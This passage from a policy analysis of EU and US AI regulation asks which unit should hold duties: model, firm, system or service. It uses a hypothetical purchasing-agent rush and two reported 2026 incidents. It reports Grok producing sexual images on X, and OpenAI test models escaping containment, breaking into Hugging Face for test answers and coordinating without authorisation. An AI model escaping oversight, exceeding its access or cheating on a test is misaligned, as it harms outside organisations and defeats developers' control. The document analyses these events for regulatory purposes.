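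A third possibility is to make the agent itself the duty-holder, as a legal person that can own property, sue and be sued. Hadfield thinks the law may well develop this way if agents become common, for the same practical reasons it came to recognise companies. The agent would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Without a strict minimum for these, its owner could give it €1,000, let it take large risks, and lose only the €1,000 if it failed. Deleting the agent would be a weak punishment unless the register connected it to any identical agent its owner started afterwards.

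A registration scheme would also need a definition of a single agent. Firm C's software might start 50 temporary assistants to compare prices and close them a minute later. Registering each one would be impractical, but if one registration covered everything C runs, revoking it over a fault at one retailer would stop all 300 from ordering.

Registration would be most useful for fraud, broken contracts and other harm with an identifiable culprit. It would do much less about the rush to order stock. Suppose the rush costs other buyers €30 million and the 300 retailers contributed equally, so each is responsible for €100,000. The register would give a café that lost €2,000 the correct names and addresses of all 300 firms. But the café would still have no practical claim, because it would have to pursue each firm for less than €7, and each could reply that its own order was lawful and reasonable.

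It could help indirectly if each entry also recorded the agent's integrator and underlying model. A regulator could then see that 300 buyers in one market used the same version of the same model, before they all made the same mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly recommends that the AI Office or another central body combine the information firms already report, since no single firm can see how agents interact.

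### Composite systems without a controlling firm

A legislator could go further and designate the composite system, meaning the buying agents, the sales agents, their tools and the firms that use them. But a designation has to give somebody a duty. MetLife could receive a notice, argue at a hearing, change its business and pay for compliance, while a set of agents that happen to trade with each other can do none of this. Its membership may also change every hour, so the group that a regulator studied might no longer exist when the decision took effect.

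Designating a composite system would therefore mean choosing a firm or public body to answer for it, and each candidate has only part of the necessary knowledge and control:

| Possible duty-holder | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, if it hosts the model | Requests to its own model | Its own model's answers |
| Firm C | Orders from its 300 customers | Its own agents |
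| Each retailer | Its own orders | Its own agent |
| A marketplace that handles all the trades | Every order and price | Trading on the marketplace |
| A public authority | Whatever firms must report | Only what the law lets it stop |

Firm C is the best of these candidates in the running example, because all 300 buyers are its customers. A law could require it to test hundreds of copies of its agent together and to watch for sudden surges in orders. But the value of these measures depends on C's large share of the market. If ten integrators each served 30 of the retailers, each would see only a modest increase in its own logs during the same surge and could stop no more than a tenth of it.

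A marketplace would be a stronger duty-holder where one exists. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. They can do this without knowing which trader or program caused the fall, because the orders pass through them. A wholesale marketplace could similarly pause sales of a product when orders rose to ten times their usual level. This resembles the designation of clearing houses in finance, where the duty-holder is the organisation that everyone's transactions pass through.

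Agents that deal directly with each other have no such meeting point. The remaining option is to give every firm that runs an agent the same modest duty, such as a spending limit or a delay before unusually large orders. Nobody would have to control the whole system, but a shared limit can make everyone act at once, as happened with money market funds in 2020. If all 300 agents had to wait exactly an hour before a large order, they would all buy an hour later. The delays would therefore have to vary between agents, and somebody would have to check that they did.

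## What each unit left unassigned in the incidents of 2026

We can use two incidents to check who had a duty under these rules and who acted on it. In the first, the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people on the social network X without their consent. One company controlled both the chatbot and the platform, so no contract or trade secret separated the people who could have prevented this. In the second, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible had never been on the market, so it was unclear whether the EU's rules for models covered it.

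### Grok's images on X

The provider of X developed Grok and has used it on the platform since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 such images of children.

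As a very large online platform under the DSA, X already had to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission will also check whether X assessed Grok's most critical functions before launching them and submitted the results. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

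Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. X could defend the omission by arguing that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical ties between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it in either case. This conclusion is hard to dispute when Grok answers inside posts on X, but less obvious when people use Grok elsewhere. The Commission has yet to settle how far "related system" extends, for Grok or for ordinary chat in ChatGPT.

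The reports discussed child sexual abuse material, but X rated its spread as a low risk because it considered its controls adequate. On protecting minors, they mostly covered age checks and minors' access to the platform. A child doesn't need an account to appear in a photograph that someone else uploads, so age checks don't protect that child.

| Unit | Duty at the time | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
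| Grok's model | Article 55 of the AI Act, for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities | Sexual images, which much weaker models can also make |
| Grok as an AI system | None aimed at this use | All such images, until the EU's ban of 2 December 2026 |
| X as a very large platform | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Probably images that people made with Grok but never posted on X |
| The user who asked for the image | Ordinary criminal law | Prevention, because this law mostly applies after the harm |

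The most important duty therefore fell on a firm with full control of the product, so dividing responsibility more finely along the supply chain would not have helped. X decided for itself what its risk assessment covered, and no regulator corrected the omission before the harm occurred.

Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed its new ban on "nudification" systems when it had not enforced the rules it already had. That criticism is convincing for images that spread on X, but the ban also covers images that nobody posts and small apps that will never have 45 million users. The ban is also easier to enforce, because a regulator has to show only that a system makes the forbidden images, regardless of the provider's own account of its risks. The European Commission says its AI Office enforces such bans for AI systems on very large platforms, so the Office can act against Grok directly.

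Staffing at the firm was also a problem. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. The EU's code of practice requires providers to give the people who manage systemic risk enough resources, but its list of specified risks does not include sexual images.

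### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and intended to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Agents working on separate tasks also began exchanging information and dividing up the work without authorisation.

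The main driver was a research model for internal use, which OpenAI (2026) states it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) describes only one of the two models as unreleased. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

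| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused, and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and widen their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
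| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads its staff to the agents and to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

One team had seen the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message exchange or what it meant. This is the best evidence in this case for treating the firm as the unit, because a test of the model's weights could not have revealed what the leaders did not know. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for supervising a developer's internal processes to address this kind of failure.

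After the incident, OpenAI used its knowledge and control to respond. It restricted access to the research model's weights, delayed some training, tightened its security and let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, although it had no role in the test and did not have a provider's duties for OpenAI's models.

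### Whether the duties covered a model under test

Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, combines this exclusion with the definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market. If a model never reaches the market, there is arguably neither a regulated model nor a provider with duties under the Act.

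This gap exists because legislators were thinking about products, which normally harm nobody outside the laboratory before release. The exclusion also lets universities and small firms experiment without preparing files for a regulator. But it is poorly suited to models that can attack other organisations while their developer is still testing them. If a developer trained ten research models and released only the safest, the Act would clearly cover that one, but the most dangerous might remain outside it.

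There are three arguments for a wider reading:

- **The released model:** GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. If it was on the EU market, OpenAI had Article 55 duties for it, and nothing in those duties suggests that they stop when the provider runs another test.
- **The shared lifecycle:** The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a released one, it could count as a version of it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't settle the question.
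- **The wording of Article 55:** The provider must assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release or use.

None of these would cover a developer that trained an entirely new model, tested it carelessly and never released anything. The first argument also depends on luck, because OpenAI might have run the same test with the research model alone.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of that incident. It sent no formal report of the later RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI sent no formal report,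 and adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. It says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

The American state laws leave less uncovered before a model is released. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risks from using its models internally, even if it never sells them. But the harm that OpenAI and Hugging Face have disclosed is far below the scale that the Act counts as catastrophic. Ordinary criminal law also fits these incidents poorly. Huxiu observes that a human who did what the models did would have committed a series of crimes, but those crimes generally require intent, and by OpenAI's account no person directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

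### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the intrusion became public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists the main powers. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a provider to withdraw a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August and include how a provider must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

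Huxiu reports that on 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests indicated that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

The Office also looked into particular incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent each company a request. In October Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how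 models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the Commission evidently thinks it may at least ask about containment. But lawyers whom Constantin cites believe the research exemption puts testing out of reach, so the Commission may be unable to fine a provider for poor containment before release.

On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It was still gathering information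 in late November.

Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), which is a small group to supervise more than 30 providers.

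The November open letter on providers' declarations identifies a deeper weakness, which is that regulators depend on what providers disclose. A regulator can test a model it knows about, but it has nothing to test if a provider fails to mention a model or leaves a chatbot out of its assessment. X's risk reports had the same weakness under a different law. The letter's signatories want the Commission to check the declarations and to proceed from questions to evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market where necessary. Whistleblowers may also reveal some of what providers omit, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for them.

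In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. The Grok case supports her warning because it harmed thousands of people but involved neither risk, whereas no injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face intrusion.

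### The retailers' agents when everyone complies

In both incidents, a single party could have stopped the harm. That is not true of the purchasing-agent example, which is most instructive if we assume that every firm follows the rules.

Suppose the 300 retailers sell coffee. Suppliers can deliver 40,000 sacks a week, and the retailers normally order 100 each, or 30,000 in total. One supplier's agent reads an outdated stock figure and mistakenly warns of a shortage. In response, each retailer's agent orders 300 sacks. The total is now 90,000, more than twice what suppliers can deliver. Prices jump, and cafés and other buyers outside the group pay €30 million more than they otherwise would.

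- **Firm A**, which trained the model, has signed the code of practice. It has tested for the four specified risks and considered how copies of its model might interact. It concluded, reasonably, that a rush to buy coffee is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.
- **Firm B**, whose fine-tuning was far below the one-third line, is not a provider. It tested its version in single negotiations, which was more than the Act required.
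- **Firm C**, which sells the agent, has no high-risk duties and has met its transparency duties by making the agent disclose that it is an AI.
- **Each retailer** set a spending limit equal to 400 sacks and had a manager approve the order. An order of 300 sacks looks sensible to a shop that expects a shortage.
- **The suppliers** run sales agents that raise prices when demand rises, as human sellers do.

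No firm has broken a rule on AI. There is probably no serious incident to report either, since higher prices are not an injury, a cyberattack or, on an ordinary reading, damage to property. If the first warning had been a lie, the supplier that sent it could be liable for fraud. If it was an honest mistake, the 300 orders that the other buyers are complaining about were lawful.

The agents in OpenAI's test also influenced one another in ways nobody had planned, but they all ran on one company's systems, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. Nobody has that power over the coffee market. C comes closest, because it could see its customers' orders triple within an hour and hold them back. But the retailers compete with each other, and a firm that decides how much each of them may buy might look like the organiser of a buying cartel. C would probably want a regulator's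 permission first, and no regulator has the job of giving it.

### Which risks each unit assigns

The following table compares four units on six kinds of risk. It assumes that the law already covers the model, firm, system or service. A risk is "assigned" if the law clearly requires someone to assess or reduce it, and "partly assigned" if the duty covers only some cases or some of the firms involved. The column for AI systems describes the high-risk rules, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

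| Risk | Model (AI Act, Article 55) | Firm (American state laws) | AI system (EU high-risk rules) | Service (DSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | **Assigned:** the provider must test and mitigate | **Assigned:** the framework must address catastrophic risk | **Partly:** only foreseeable misuse of the system | **Partly:** only effects within the DSA's four categories |
| Poor internal security | **Partly:** covers the model and its infrastructure, but perhaps not research models | **Partly:** covers unreleased weights, but not secret training methods | **Unassigned:** covers the finished system, not the laboratory | **Unassigned:** covers the service's design and use |
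| Harmful modification | **Partly:** small modifiers have no duties | **Partly:** only the original developer has duties, for catastrophic risk | **Assigned:** the system's provider must test it, whoever caused the fault | **Partly:** only if the modified model affects the service |
| Harmful integration | **Partly:** the provider must consider foreseeable uses, but the integrator has no duty | **Partly:** only the original developer has duties, for catastrophic risk | **Assigned:** the system's provider and deployer both have duties | **Partly:** the limits of "related systems" are unsettled |
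| Mass reach | **Partly:** the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities | **Unassigned:** many small harms are not one catastrophic incident | **Partly:** each provider assesses only its own system | **Assigned:** the number of users triggers the duty |
| Interaction between firms | **Partly:** the code lists it as a source of risk, for one provider's models at a time | **Unassigned:** each framework covers one developer's models | **Unassigned:** each provider assesses only its own system | **Partly:** only on the designated service |

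Every risk is fully assigned under at least one unit except poor internal security, which was central to the Hugging Face case, and interaction between firms, which caused the coffee shortage. Legislators could close the first gap fairly simply by extending a firm's duties to the models it is testing, because the firm controls its own laboratory. The second gap is much harder to close because there is no one to hold the duty for the composite system. None of these laws designates such a system, so the table has no column for it.

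Together, the assigned cells also offer less protection than they appear to. The law assigns responsibility for harmful integration only for uses on the high-risk list, and for mass reach only for platforms and search engines. A purchasing agent falls into none of these categories, so most of the right half of the table is empty for Firm C. And as X showed, a duty-holder can ignore a duty that the law does assign.

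### When a duty on one firm lowers safety

If every unit has gaps, an obvious answer is to designate several. The game-theoretic study by Laufer and colleagues gives some theoretical support for this. In its model, a general-purpose developer invests in safety first, and then a specialist does.

The earlier numerical example, in which each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, also shows how far the backfiring extends. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5, for a final safety of 1, and earns 0.75. If a regulator holds only the specialist to a minimum for final safety, the developer can add nothing and let the specialist add just enough to meet it. The developer's half of the revenue then equals the minimum, so it prefers to add nothing whenever the minimum is above 0.75.

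| Minimum that the specialist must reach | What the developer does | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Adds 0.5, as before | 1 |
| Between 0.75 and 1 | Adds nothing | The minimum, so lower than before |
| Between 1 and 4 | Adds just enough to keep the specialist in business | The minimum, so higher than before |
| Above 4 | Leaves the market, because no sharing of the work pays | No product |

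The rule backfires only if it is weaker than what the firms would have done anyway but strong enough for the developer to rely on. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists in every version of this simple game in which both firms get part of the revenue. The range is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue. A developer with 80 per cent stops contributing its usual share once the rule's minimum reaches about 0.61, while one with 20 per cent does so only at 0.9.

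A strong rule on the specialist alone raises safety but reduces the specialist's earnings. At a minimum of 1.2, the developer earns about 1.19 and the specialist earns nothing. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.6 and the finished product to reach 1.2, final safety is the same, but each firm earns 1.2 − 0.6² = 0.84, more than either earned without regulation.

A private agreement between the firms to do this would not hold. Once the developer had added its 0.6, the specialist would earn 0.85 by adding only 0.5, slightly more than the 0.84 it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would foresee this and not add the extra safety. A legal minimum for both firms makes the promise credible.

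Holding only the developer to a minimum does not backfire in this example. A minimum of 0.6 raises final safety to 1.1 and lowers the developer's profit slightly, to 0.74. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same general pattern. Regulation backfired when it fell mainly on the specialist and set the minimum slightly below the unregulated level. When the rule applied only to the specialist, the developer tended to invest only in performance and leave safety to the specialist.

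This is a reason to worry about laws that put duties only on deployers and integrators, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be. The study contains no data from real firms. It reduces safety to a single number and assumes that everyone can observe that number, that more safety brings in more revenue, and that no firm breaks the rules. X's reports and the disputes over incident reporting suggest that the last assumption is especially unrealistic.

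The model also leaves out two of the risks in the table. By assumption, the specialist can only maintain or increase the developer's level of safety, so the model excludes fine-tuning that removes safeguards and fine-tuning like Firm B's, which made a sound AI model too credulous. Because each product's safety depends only on the firms that built it, the model also cannot represent harm that arises when products from different firms interact. It can show that regulating both A and C may be better than regulating C alone, but not that regulating both would prevent the coffee shortage.

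### What it costs to combine units

Designating several units creates duplicate work. A service like Grok on X can now require a risk assessment for the model, another for the platform, and checks on whether the chatbot breaks the ban on nudification. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that one event may also trigger reporting duties under different EU laws, and that the draft tries to limit the overlap.

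Some of the apparent duplication is useful because the assessments cover different things. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis of ChatGPT is summarised by Uuk, argues that a provider's documentation under the AI Act can inform the risk assessment under the DSA but cannot replace it. A laboratory test may show how often a model gives a wrong election date, but not how many voters will see it. Böswald wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their assessments and use a shared list of risks. This would save regulators work too, which matters because 40 people do most of the safety supervision.

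The other cost is that each duty-holder may rely on the others. Suppose a developer and an integrator each check a product, and a careful check finds 80 per cent of serious faults. If the two checks are independent, the share of faults that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent.

One careful firm working alone would miss 20 per cent, so the second duty is very valuable. But if each firm relaxes because the other is also checking, and finds only half of the faults, they miss

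0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

Two duties then give a worse result than one. Even when both firms check carefully, a second check may add little if it uses the same tests, because it will tend to miss the same faults. If A and C both test the purchasing agent only in single negotiations, neither will find out what 300 of these agents do together.

Laufer and colleagues' example suggests that a partial remedy is to give each firm its own minimum instead of one shared standard that either could meet. The EU's rules do this only in part. The model's provider has duties for the model and X has duties for its platform, but the presumption in Recital 118 of the AI Act means a platform's work under the DSA can also count towards its AI Act duties. That saves money when the first assessment is thorough. X's assessments did not mention Grok, so a regulator that relied on them would have had no assessment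 of it under either law.
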